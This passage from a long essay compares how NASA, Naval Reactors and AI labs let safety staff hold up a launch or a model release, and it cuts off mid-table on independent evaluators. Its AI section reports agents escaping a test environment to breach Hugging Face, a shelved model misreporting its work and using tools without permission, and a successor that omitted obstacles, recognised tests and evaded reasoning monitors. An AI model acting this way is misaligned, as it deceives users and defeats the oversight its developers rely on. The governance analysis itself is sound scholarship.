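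Most of his working methods survived as well. In 2003 Bowman, his third successor, still interviewed every candidate for an engineering job at headquarters and every officer who applied to operate a reactor. He also received the letters and the pink copies, and supervised sea trials, as before. The eight-year term remains too. In *Statement of Admiral William Houston* (May 2024), Houston described himself as in the first year of his. The term doesn't guarantee continuity, since Admiral John Richardson left in 2015, after less than three years, to become head of the Navy.

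The program's safety does not seem to have depended on Rickover himself. It had accumulated about 1,800 reactor-years by May 1979 and probably around 2,200 by the time he left, so roughly 70% of its accident-free operation has come under other directors. But they inherited proven designs and a staff he had chosen and trained. About a quarter of his headquarters engineers in 1979 had been in the program for more than twenty years. His successors also seem to have shared his belief in open disagreement, so it is uncertain whether the written rules would protect engineers from a director who disliked it.

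## Separating the power to stop from the program manager: NASA since 2003

At Naval Reactors, safety disputes went to the director. After losing Columbia in 2003, NASA tried to move some safety decisions away from the person running the program. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board had wanted an independent technical authority, an engineer or office outside the program manager's control, to have "complete control over specifications and requirements, and waivers to them" (*Executive Summary*). A Shuttle manager who wanted to keep flying despite the foam strikes would then have needed permission from someone who wasn't responsible for meeting a launch date.

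### What NASA built

In 2003 NASA created the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, which does its own tests and analysis on difficult problems in programs run by others. It now works under the agency's chief engineer. Programs have to give it the data it asks for and respond to its findings. The center can't stop a launch, but it can produce the kind of evidence Columbia's engineers lacked, even when a program manager has declined to pay for it.

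NASA also set up separate technical authorities for engineering, safety and health. According to NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*, they cover all its space flight programs, not just the Shuttle. Under NASA's management rules in force in May 2025, their power comes from the Administrator, who heads the agency, and passes down through the chief engineer, the safety chief and the chief medical officer to people assigned to each program. Their salaries don't come from program money. An engineer who holds this authority at a NASA center gets her performance appraisal from the center, so a program manager she opposes can't cut her salary or write her a bad review.

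The separation is incomplete, because the program manager must agree to the choice of the program's engineering authority and so can presumably keep out someone known to be difficult. The manager also remains ultimately responsible for safety, cost and schedule together, so the break with the old system is smaller than the board's words "complete control" suggest.

When a decision leaves some risk to safety, the relevant technical authorities must formally concur. If the risk is to people, those people or their official representative must also consent. The manager accepts the risk only after these steps.

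### How an engineer files a dissent

Suppose an engineer thinks a valve on a crew capsule needs another test, but the program manager has decided to fly without one. Under NASA's rules, the engineer can agree, disagree but fully support the decision, or raise a formal dissent. To dissent formally, she has to believe that the decision is against NASA's interests and important enough for higher management to review, according to NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023). NASA's training presentation *Dissenting Opinion Process* lists "The other alternative is better" among the remarks that do not qualify.

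1. She and the manager write up the dispute together. They set out the facts they agree on, each side's reasons and what each recommends, and both must approve the document. If time is short they can present it orally and do the paperwork afterwards.

2. The document goes to the next level of management, and the level above that is told about it. At least two levels above the original decision therefore know that someone objects.

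3. Management decides and puts its answer in writing. The engineer gets a copy, and the answer becomes part of the program's record.

4. If she is still dissatisfied, she can appeal to one level after another until she reaches the Administrator, who has the last word. The director of her center can ask for a faster route.

If a technical authority and the program manager disagree, their superiors try to settle the dispute together at each level, and the Administrator again makes the final decision.

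Work does not automatically stop during an appeal. Under the rules, the appeal should be answered before the step goes ahead "whenever possible", but the manager may "proceed at risk" after informing the next level up on both sides. That is reasonable for a design choice, which can be redone at some expense if the manager loses the appeal, but not for a launch, which cannot be undone. Under a separate rule, technical authorities must concur in safety risks, so their refusal should hold up a launch until somebody higher settles the matter. An ordinary engineer cannot hold up a launch this way.

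Under these rules, when Rodney Rocha's manager refused to pass on the request for pictures during Columbia's flight, Rocha could have insisted on a document that two further levels of management would see. He would still have had to start the process and write the document with the manager who had just refused him.

### Hearing, appeal and veto

Organizations often describe three powers with very different effects as giving safety staff a voice. A right to be heard obliges someone to listen and usually to reply. A right of appeal lets staff take the objection to a different person, who can reverse the decision. A veto lets them stop a step even if the director wants to proceed.

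The reviewers in the earlier example approved 20% of unsafe steps and 90% of safe ones. Suppose the manager, the technical authority and the Administrator each approve steps at these rates, and that objections never change the manager's mind.

| What the technical authority can do | False goes, as a share of unsafe steps | False holds, as a share of safe steps |
|---|---|---|
| Be heard | 20% | 10% |
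| Appeal to an Administrator who judges independently | 7.2% | 10.9% |
| Appeal to an Administrator who automatically backs the manager half the time | 13.6% | 10.5% |
| Veto | 4% | 19% |

With an appeal, an unsafe step goes ahead only if the manager approves it and the other two don't both reject it (0.2 × (1 − 0.8²) = 0.072). An appeal therefore provides four-fifths of the safety benefit of a veto and adds hardly any false holds. But the benefit depends on the Administrator's independence. If the Administrator always backed the manager, an appeal would be no more useful than a hearing.

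NASA's technical authorities can refuse to concur, which should stop the program manager, but the Administrator can overrule them. In May 2026 NASA reorganized its headquarters, and the offices that run its programs began reporting directly to the Administrator, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Announces Major Reorganization* (2026). The Administrator, who makes the final decision in a dispute, is now also the direct boss of one side. Amit Kshatriya, the associate administrator, also became chief engineer, so an engineering appeal seems to go through one fewer independent person. The safety and medical authorities still have their own chiefs.

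### STS-121: overruled with reasons

The Shuttle's second flight after Columbia, STS-121 in July 2006, tested the new arrangement. The worry was again foam from the external fuel tank, where 37 insulated brackets, called ice-frost ramps, held pipes and cables in place. Engineers believed the ramps would not shed pieces heavier than 0.2 pounds (90 g), but couldn't prove it.

Spaceflight Now reported that NASA had tried to redesign the ramps, but a large chunk of the new version blew off in a wind tunnel, while the old one lost only a little foam. The engineers could not agree on what to do next. In April, according to SpaceNews, Administrator Michael Griffin ended the argument by announcing that the Shuttle would fly with the old ramps while NASA looked for a better design.

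Bryan O'Connor, the safety chief, and Chris Scolese, the chief engineer, opposed this in April and voted "no-go" at the flight readiness review in June. O'Connor, who had deferred to Shuttle management over the Columbia pictures, this time put his opposition on the official certificate. Others objected too, including an engineering group covering propulsion across three NASA centers, which rated the risk unacceptable and warned that a catastrophe "could easily happen in the life of the program", according to NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006). Discovery would be the first Shuttle to fly with a system that NASA had formally classed as an "unacceptable risk".

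O'Connor and Scolese wanted NASA to fix the ramps before flying. But Harwood (2006), in *Opposition to flight hinges on risk to shuttle, not crew*, reported that they added handwritten notes to the certificate saying they did not oppose Griffin's decision. They thought NASA might lose the orbiter because of foam, but not the crew, who could wait in the International Space Station for a rescue.

Griffin also relied on the crew being able to shelter on the station. "I do not see this as being a crew loss situation", he said in *NASA Chief Michael Griffin's STS-121 Flight Rationale Explained*. He wanted to finish building the station, and the government planned to retire the Shuttle in 2010, so a long wait would have left less time for the remaining flights. According to Spaceflight Now, he told reporters that he would try to shut down the Shuttle program if NASA lost another orbiter.

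Griffin's argument was reasonable, but it relied on a rescue by a second Shuttle, presumably launched on a tank with the same ramps. If foam had crippled Discovery, NASA would have had to fly the suspect design again, despite strong new evidence against it, or keep two crews on the station while it found another way to bring the Shuttle crew home.

Discovery launched on 4 July and landed safely on 17 July. At a later readiness review, O'Connor's and Scolese's offices again voted no-go over the ramps without objecting to the flight, according to a briefing published by SpaceRef.

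NASA handled this objection much better than it had handled objections in 2003. The decision-maker heard it directly and answered it in public, and the record shows who accepted the risk. The dissenters' right of appeal was worth little, however, because an appeal would have gone to Griffin, who had chosen the old ramps two months before the review.

It is less clear how junior engineers saw the episode. Days before the launch, Charles Camarda, an astronaut who headed engineering at the Johnson Space Center, emailed colleagues that he had been forced out of that job. He gave no specific reason, and NASA declined to comment. Whatever the reason, his departure during a safety dispute was unlikely to encourage others to speak up.

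### STS-119: managers agreed to wait

NASA handled a technical doubt differently in 2009, before shuttle flight STS-119. On a mission the previous November, a piece had broken off a valve that fed hydrogen gas back to the fuel tank to keep up its pressure. Discovery was due to launch on 12 February, but engineers couldn't yet say how likely another break was or how much damage a loose fragment could do to the pipes downstream. A long readiness review on 20 February ended without a launch date. The engineers ran more tests and found a better way to inspect the valves for cracks, and Discovery flew on 15 March.

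No senior official had to overrule anyone. The managers treated the missing evidence as a reason to wait, which the managers at Marshall had refused to do the night before the Challenger launch. Waiting was also easier because it delayed the flight by about a month. The ramps, by contrast, had needed a redesign that might have taken far longer, and NASA's first attempt to redesign them had made them worse.

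### Starliner: a safe decision from a bad process

Boeing's Starliner capsule carried its first astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, to the space station in June 2024. Five thrusters failed as it approached, and for a time the capsule could not move forward. Controllers recovered four of the thrusters, and the capsule docked. NASA and Boeing spent the summer arguing about whether the astronauts should return in it. In August NASA decided to bring Starliner back empty, and the astronauts returned on a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

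The decision put caution ahead of an expensive program's reputation, which looked like a success for the reforms. NASA's safety chief, Russ DeLoach, had also spoken of fighting "organizational silence". An investigation that NASA released in February 2026 was less flattering. It drew on 66 interviews, according to The Space Review's *We failed them*. People described shouting in meetings, and one called it "probably the ugliest environment that I've been in". Some felt they had to show that Starliner was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show that it was safe. The Columbia board had criticized the same reversal of the burden of proof.

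The program's leaders seemed to have decided early that the crew should return in Starliner. *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* (Roberto, 2026) quotes one interviewee's account of how colleagues reacted: "Why bother? He's driving in one direction and that's what he wants." In the model of speaking up, these people had decided that *p*, the chance of being heeded, was too low. The technical authorities felt that managers undervalued or ignored them. More data analysis happened only after what the investigators called "governance intervention", so the separate authorities made a difference only when someone above the program stepped in.

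The formal dissent process played a surprisingly small part. The Space Review reported that there were rumors of formal dissents during the summer, but that officials said there was nothing to dissent from because NASA had not yet decided anything. Under the rules, the process starts only after a decision. But a team can settle a question in practice weeks before anyone announces a decision, by choosing which tests to run and whose analysis to show first, and the process leaves those choices to the program.

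It was also unclear who was in charge of the Starliner flight. SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* (2026) reports that the investigation found overlapping roles between the commercial crew program, the station program and Boeing. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on NASA's outside safety panel, said that declaring a mishap or a serious close call soon after docking would have made the lines of authority much clearer. NASA did not classify the flight as a mishap until February 2026. The panel now wants NASA to require a prompt declaration, and its annual report lists technical authority among the agency's biggest challenges, according to NASA.

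The investigators traced some of the pressure to NASA's worthy aim of having two companies able to carry crews, so that one could fly if the other was grounded. The program's managers became attached to Starliner's success, and the aim led them to accept more risk with the capsule. But it was also much easier to refuse to use Starliner because SpaceX could bring the astronauts home. Some interviewees thought that managers with Shuttle experience were still reasoning as they had when there was no alternative.

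### Artemis II: a hearing after the decision

Artemis II took four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026. On the uncrewed Artemis I flight in 2022, the Orion capsule's heat shield had lost charred material in more than 100 places. NASA's Office of Inspector General, the agency's internal auditor, warned in *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (2024) that this posed significant risks to a crew. A similar shield was already on the Artemis II capsule.

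NASA's engineers concluded that gas had built up inside the shield material and cracked it. They found that the less permeable parts were damaged most, and that the flight path had contributed because the capsule dipped into the atmosphere, rose again and then descended. NASA decided to keep the shield and change the path. An independent team led by Paul Hill, a former Shuttle flight director, reviewed the explanation and accepted it. According to The Planetary Society's *What's keeping the Artemis astronauts safe?*, NASA had called the team in only after its engineers had an explanation they trusted. Reviewing a finished explanation is easier to arrange than a second investigation, but less likely to find a different cause.

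Camarda, who had retired from NASA, thought the agency did not understand the problem well enough to fly a crew. AccuWeather reported that he said he had spent months trying to get its leaders to listen. On 8 January 2026 Jared Isaacman, who had been Administrator for three weeks, invited him and another former astronaut, Danny Olivas, to headquarters. Engineers and the Orion program manager joined from Houston.

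Camarda wrote in *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns* that he was not allowed to present his case at the meeting, and that Isaacman began it by declaring the decision final. Berger (2026), who attended as a reporter, also wrote in *Is Orion's heat shield really safe?* that Isaacman opened by accepting the plan to fly. According to Berger, the meeting lasted more than three hours, and the engineers presented their data, including tests of what would happen if they were wrong.

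Camarda therefore got a detailed answer but no appeal. As a retired employee, he had no standing under the dissent rules, and NASA owed him less than it owed its own engineers. Still, an agency that wants to find its mistakes should let a critic present his argument before it replies. NASA's three hours of explanation were unlikely to reveal a flaw in its own reasoning, though they could have revealed one in Camarda's.

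Olivas, who had served on the independent review team, called the Orion shield "a deviant heat shield" that NASA would not want to give its astronauts, but he supported the flight, according to KEYT. His view separates two issues that the public argument often treated as one. The shield did not behave as its designers intended, but a flight could still be safe if NASA understood the fault and left enough margin.

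At the flight readiness review on 12 March, Kshatriya asked whether anyone had concerns or disagreed. The officials sat quietly for a while to give people time, and nobody objected, KWBU (2026) reported. The crew listened from Houston. A deliberate pause is better than a quick question, but Stanley Reinartz's question to the Challenger teleconference also met with silence from people who had serious doubts. NASA would have learned more by collecting written views before the meeting. But its engineers had by then argued about the shield for more than three years, so the silence may have meant that most of them were satisfied.

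The crew came home safely. According to an article reposted by *Raumfahrt*, Hill told the safety panel, of which he is also a member, that inspectors had found about nine places where the shield had lost charred material. He called its condition "highly satisfying". Hill had an interest in the result because he had led the team that endorsed NASA's plan, but a count of such places depends less on opinion than most engineering judgments do.

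### Judging an overruling by its result

The safe landings of STS-121 and Artemis II are weak evidence that Griffin and Isaacman were right. Long runs of safe flights had reassured Shuttle managers before each accident, and one safe flight is even weaker evidence.

Suppose that before a launch you think the critics, who put the risk of killing the crew at 1 in 20, and the managers, who put it at 1 in 1,000, are equally likely to be right. After a safe landing, the chance that the critics were right falls only from 50% to about 49% (0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.999)). A safe landing also doesn't make a 1 in 20 risk acceptable if it was too high before the launch.

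The heat shield provides better evidence than the crew's survival. NASA had said that changing the flight path would reduce the damage, and the Orion program manager had predicted before the flight that some charred material would still come off, according to National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test*. Suppose such a large drop in damage had a 90% chance of occurring if NASA's explanation was right, and a 20% chance if it was wrong. Seeing it would raise the probability that NASA was right from 50% to about 82%. That is a good reason to trust the explanation more on the next flight, but a weaker defense of the decision to put a crew on this one, because NASA did not have the result when it decided.

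The same reasoning applies to a decision to stop. Starliner landed safely without its crew, so Wilmore and Williams would probably have survived the trip. But during the descent a different thruster failed, in the part of the capsule that carries the crew. That left one working thruster for turning the capsule in one direction, and the investigators concluded that losing it too would have killed anyone aboard. The safe landing therefore doesn't by itself show that keeping the two in orbit for months was a false hold.

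## Who can stop a model at an AI lab

A spacecraft has an obvious last chance to stop, just before launch. An AI lab can wrongly decide to go ahead on at least three occasions, when it trains a model, when it lets its own staff use it, and when it releases it to customers. Most public attention goes to release, but a model can do damage before then. In July 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, disclosed that AI agents had escaped from one of its test environments and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' models. One of the models responsible was unreleased, and OpenAI has since deactivated it, Fortune (2026) reported. In a later account of its safety work, OpenAI said it believed the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the breach, which would mean that outsiders were less protected from the models it was still testing than from those it sold.

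### The written rules

The large labs publish policies on severe risks from their models. The table combines versions of these policies from 2024 and 2025 with what the companies have since disclosed about their ownership and unreleased models.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | xAI (SpaceX) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff | Staff who test models and assess risks | Staff who prepare a safety case | No named body |
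| Who decides | Chief executive, or someone he designates | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer | Councils of senior staff | No named person; in practice Musk |
| Who can overrule | The board and its Safety and Security Committee | Board of directors | In practice, Google's top management | Nobody |
| Who appoints and removes the decider | Company board, which the OpenAI Foundation appoints | Board; a trust elects most of its members | Google's top management | Musk controls the vote |
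| Training and internal use | Safeguards required during development at the highest risk level | Risk reports cover some unreleased models | Review of large-scale internal use for some risks | No named approver |

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group studies test results and recommends safeguards. Sam Altman, the chief executive, or someone he designates then makes the final decision. Altman or his designee also appoints the group's members, who serve one-year terms.

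The main check on Altman is the Safety and Security Committee. He was a member when OpenAI created it in May 2024. He left that September, and the committee gained the power to delay a release. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, and the committee stayed with the foundation. Under terms agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, it can demand safeguards or halt a release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, could observe the corporation's board but not sit on it. The committee has a formal veto, but apart from Kolter, nearly all the foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the corporation's board at the time, so most of the people who could overrule him on safety also supervised the business.

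Anthropic's October 2024 policy gave the final decision to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a responsible scaling officer, whose role is to ensure that the company follows the policy. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took that job the same month. A co-founder is harder to intimidate than an ordinary employee, but Kaplan also helped set the research plans he was supposed to check, so he was hardly the kind of independent technical authority the Columbia board wanted.

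The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's directors, cannot directly veto a model. Under the 2024 policy, the company had to share its decision with the trust and the board before releasing a model that needed stronger safeguards. Trustees who objected would have had to persuade the directors or eventually replace them, and replacing directors takes much longer than releasing a model.

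Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, relies on committees. Under its September 2025 framework, staff must document why a model with certain dangerous abilities is safe enough, and a body such as its AGI Safety Council must accept their case before release. For some risks, the same rule applies to large-scale use inside the company. The framework doesn't name one person responsible for the result, an omission Rickover would have disliked. It also doesn't cover what happens if Google's chief executive disagrees with a council. Other shareholders could not easily settle such a dispute, because Google's two founders hold a majority of the votes in its parent company, Alphabet.

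xAI's August 2025 framework was the vaguest about people. The company said it intended to assign "risk owners" but didn't identify anyone who could refuse Musk. It was more specific than its rivals about one kind of test, though, requiring a model to lie less than half the time on a benchmark of honesty. A rule can therefore be precise and still allow a great deal.

These policies have some legal force in California. SB 53, a state law in effect since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. But each company writes its own framework and can change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company may therefore be able to avoid a fine by weakening a rule instead of breaking it.

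### Dismissing the director

OpenAI's board used its strongest formal power on 17 November 2023, when four of its six directors removed Altman as chief executive. They said he had not been consistently candid with them. The nonprofit board controlled the company, and investors had no vote on it, including Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion. Altman returned as chief executive five days later.

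The dispute was partly about how new products were approved. In 2025 Keach Hagey reported in The Wall Street Journal that Altman had told directors that a joint safety board of OpenAI and Microsoft had approved three additions to GPT-4. When the director Helen Toner asked for proof, she found that the safety board had approved only one. According to Hagey, Altman later told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that the legal department had said another model did not need the safety board's review. Murati asked the company's top lawyer, who didn't know where Altman had got that impression.

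After Altman's return, a new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm concluded in March 2024 that the removal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that Altman's conduct did not require the board to remove him. These findings are compatible with Hagey's account, because directors who can't rely on what the chief executive tells them could worry that they can't check safety, even if they don't think any particular product is dangerous.

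OpenAI's directors gave staff and the public very little explanation for removing Sam Altman, so few of them could judge whether the decision was right. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any employees who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had removed Altman, also signed it. Many employees also stood to make money from a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. When Altman returned, three of those four directors left the board.

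After Microsoft's offer, the directors could still remove Altman from OpenAI, but much of the company would then have moved to Microsoft, where the board would have had no authority. For a director worried about careless development, insisting on the dismissal could have been worse than giving in. The Reagan administration did not face this problem when it retired Rickover, because nobody could take the Navy's reactors to a competitor.

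Altman's reinstatement doesn't show that a board can't stop a model, because halting a single release is easier than dismissing a popular chief executive. Employees who would leave with him might well accept a month's delay to one product. The Safety and Security Committee now has the power to halt a release, but its members know what happened to the last directors who confronted Altman, which may make them more reluctant to use it.

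### Anthropic's promise to pause

A company can also try to bind its director in advance. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if it could not keep its safety measures ahead of their abilities. This put the burden of proof on those who wanted to continue. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with one without a unilateral commitment to pause.

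Kaplan told Time that stopping would not have helped anyone while competitors raced ahead. Anthropic also argued that the tests were less conclusive than it had hoped, so for long periods nobody could show clearly whether a model was dangerous. Some of the strongest safeguards, such as security against a determined government, were probably beyond any single company. According to Time, Anthropic now promised to delay development if its leaders believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised to report regularly on the risks of its models and publish a plan for reducing them.

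Around the same time, Anthropic refused demands from the Pentagon, and the Defense Department cut its use of Claude. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). This was fresh evidence that rivals would not wait, but losing a customer to a competitor does not mean that a refusal failed to reduce the danger.

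Suppose that Anthropic's next model has a 2% chance of causing a disaster, and that each of two rivals' models independently has a 4% chance. If all three companies go ahead, the chance of at least one disaster is about 9.7% (1 − 0.98 × 0.96²). If Anthropic alone stops, it falls to 7.8%. To justify continuing because its rivals will, Anthropic must therefore also believe that its presence makes them safer, perhaps because they copy its research or because it helps to pass better laws. In this invented example, continuing reduces the total risk only if Anthropic's withdrawal would raise each rival's risk from 4% to at least about 5%.

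That belief is not absurd, but it is hard to check and convenient for a company that wants to keep going. The physicist Max Tegmark, who campaigns for AI regulation, blamed the companies for the race that they said left them no choice. He told Axios that the race might not have escalated if they "had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law", according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*. Chris Painter of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, took the change as a sign that safety methods were not keeping up with the models. He told Time that without a clear tripwire, danger could build up gradually, with no single moment that would set off an alarm.

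The old promise was meant to hold even when keeping it would hurt the company. It was weaker than it looked, because Anthropic's board could amend the policy after consulting the trust. Anthropic changed the wording before it had to choose publicly between halting its most advanced training and breaking its word. The new version is more honest about what Anthropic is likely to do, but the decision now depends on how its leaders judge the race and the danger. By August 2026 the company had produced a 186-page report and said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards described there, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

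### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, had "critical" cyber capabilities, the top level in its Preparedness Framework. It expanded testing and paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that a model at this level, with suitable tools, could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, with stronger protections.

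A written rule seems to have mattered here, because the threshold existed before the model did and reaching it triggered extra work. Even so, OpenAI judged for itself whether Astra had reached the threshold and whether the new protections were good enough. Altman described the slowdown as the action OpenAI had always promised to take "if we felt that model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety", which makes the trigger the judgment of the company's leaders.

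The next version went differently. OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, and it was better than earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. On 28 September The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the release over concerns that researchers had raised during internal testing. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, described two areas in which the model had become worse than its predecessor:

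- It was more deceptive, and did not always tell users truthfully what it had and hadn't done.
- It pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes reached for outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

After the newspaper's report, OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In CNN's *‘Didn’t quite meet the bar’* (2026), Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained the decision as a trade-off. Developers want a model to keep going when it meets an obstacle, which Jain called avoiding laziness, but they also want it to stay within the task. Astra had improved on laziness but fell short on staying within the task. Persistence makes an agent more useful, but also more likely to try to get around restrictions meant to stop it.

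This is a somewhat encouraging case of safety dissent. Researchers noticed a problem and reported it, and the company gave up a product launch on the eve of its annual developer conference. But CNN named neither the researchers nor the person who made the final decision, who under the framework should have been Altman or someone he designated. Without knowing who they were or what they said to each other, readers can't tell whether the researchers had to argue for the decision or everyone agreed at once. If everyone agreed, the episode is little evidence of how OpenAI treats people who disagree with its director.

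OpenAI did not abandon the whole 6.1 series. On 26 October it published safety results for a different model, GPT-6.1 Terra. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists tests of whether that model ignored warnings or deceived users, behaviors close to those that had led to Astra's cancellation. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation.

OpenAI says it applied its strongest safeguards yet to the new model and strengthened internal protections against models acting without authorization. It also adjusted which dangerous requests the model would refuse, after finding that users could more easily trick it into answering them. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the system card, the safety document published with the release. On most tests of alignment, or how well a model does what people want, GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well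 as GPT-6 Astra. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz thinks the similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because tests become more misleading as models learn to recognize them.

### A rule or a choice

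OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it was less honest about its work than GPT-6 Astra. It then released GPT-6.2 Astra, which was also less forthcoming than GPT-6 Astra in at least one respect. So OpenAI cannot have had a simple rule against releasing a model that reports its work less honestly than the last one. The second decline may have been much smaller, or improvements elsewhere may have made up for it, and either could be a good reason to release the model. But somebody had to make that judgment, and there was no published figure for Jain's "bar" that outsiders could compare with the results.

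OpenAI also had fairly little to lose by cancelling the model. GPT-6 Astra was already on sale, and the company expected its next models to be more capable than the one it dropped. Altman had another reason to look careful that month, because he had just supported Amodei's call for the industry to slow down. In the terms of the brake example, a false hold would have done little harm, and a director who cared only moderately about safety might have made the same decision.

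Suppose that a binding rule would have stopped a model with these test results 95% of the time, and that a director free to choose would have stopped it 60% of the time, since stopping meant losing little. If the two explanations started out equally likely, the cancellation would raise the probability of a binding rule to only about 61% (0.95 ÷ 1.55). If stopping had meant losing a year, and a free director would have done so only 10% of the time, the cancellation would have raised it to about 90%. These figures leave out the release of GPT-6.2 Astra, which is evidence against a binding rule. The best reading is that OpenAI's leaders chose to cancel the model, guided by tests and by staff they were willing to listen to.

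Kate Devlin, a professor of AI and society at King's College London, called OpenAI's decision to cancel the release a reminder that the companies, not regulators, "get to decide what is safe" (Sunil, 2026, *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety concerns*). David Krueger of the University of Montreal, who wants a pause in AI development, welcomed the cancellation but said that nobody understands AI well enough to build it safely. His objection would apply equally to a model that had passed all of OpenAI's tests.

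### Models that stay inside

A lab may still use a model internally after cancelling its release. Jain said OpenAI wanted its models to be safe inside and outside the company, but described the "extremely high bar" as the standard for models it ships to users. CNN did not report whether staff would keep using GPT-6.1 Astra.

In August, Anthropic disclosed a "Model 2" that it had no plans to release but that staff used heavily for coding, work by AI agents and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026). The company called it one of many exploratory versions. A model that writes a lab's code and produces its data can affect later models even if no customer sees it, so the decision to let staff use it deserves as much scrutiny as a launch.

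On 24 November 2026, Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* reported that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. The report drew on more than 20 interviews with people familiar with the companies' internal discussions, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*. Some thought people could stay in control of even much stronger models, while others wanted to pause training. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

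OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

Twenty interviews can't establish how many employees share these fears, and worried people may be more willing to talk to a reporter. But employees at these two labs are voicing their doubts, to one another and to Axios, and they can't take those doubts to anyone who could stop the training. This suggests that the silence described in the research on speaking up is not the main problem there.

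Anthropic's reply was right about internal use, as the Hugging Face breach had already shown. Keeping a model internal also removes some of the people who might object to it. Customers can't complain about a model they haven't used, and independent researchers can't examine it without the company's permission. The clearest power of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is to halt a release, and that power doesn't apply to a model the company doesn't plan to release.

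After Anthropic's stock market debut, Amodei said the company would not speed up training or deployment until it was confident enough that its models were safe and that people would stay in control. He also promised not to give in to pressure from business or politicians. He may well mean it, but investors and staff have only his word, and he would judge whether the company was confident enough. Under a stricter arrangement, the trust-elected directors would have to approve each large training run, and heavy use of each new model inside the company, before it began.

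## How independent red teams and outside evaluators are

The leaders of an AI lab largely judge for themselves whether a model is safe enough, so much depends on who checks their evidence. A red team is a group of people assigned to find failures in a system or plan, and its members may be staff or outsiders. An outside evaluator is an organization, not owned by the developer, that tests a system or reviews the developer's evidence about it. Labs often describe such checkers as independent, but a team can be free of the director in one respect and depend on the director in another. It helps to ask five questions:

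1. Who appoints the team, and who can dismiss it?
2. Who pays for its work?
3. What may it see?
4. Who may edit or block its report?
5. Must the decision wait for its findings?

A director can weaken a red team or outside evaluator without forbidding objections. The director can choose mild critics, or not invite a harsh one back. If the team's money comes from the director's budget, the director can shrink its next contract. The team may be given a polished summary instead of the raw data, and an editor can change "unsafe" to "needs further work" in its report. If the decision doesn't have to wait for the report, the director can go ahead before reading it.

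Short deadlines are an especially effective way to limit what a red team finds because they don't look like interference. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one of every 500 long tests, and a team can run 20 tests a day. In ten working days, the team has a 33% chance of seeing the behavior at least once (1 − 0.998²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.33). In thirty days, it has a 70% chance. If the director allows only ten days, the team will probably report that it found no problem, even though the director hid nothing.

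Companies' right to block reviews distorts what the public sees. Suppose evaluators complete 100 reviews, 20 of them seriously critical, and companies block half of the critical ones. Readers then see 90 reviews, of which only 11% are seriously critical. Announcing each review at the start would largely solve this, because readers could treat a missing review as a warning.

The table applies the five questions to four kinds of checker. The entries for the two government bodies are based on terms they published in 2024 and 2025.

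| | Red team inside a lab | METR | UK AI Security Institute | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and dismisses | The lab's managers | METR itself, but a lab can stop inviting it | The UK science ministry | The US Commerce Department |
| Who pays | The lab | Donors; labs give free use of models | UK taxpayers | US taxpayers |
| What it may see | Potentially almost everything, if managers agree | From ten days of model access to eleven weeks among staff | Models before release, if the lab agrees | Models before and after release, if the lab agrees |
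| Who may edit or block | The lab's managers | The lab may usually remove non-public information | The institute publishes selected results, without sensitive material | The department, within its agreements with labs |
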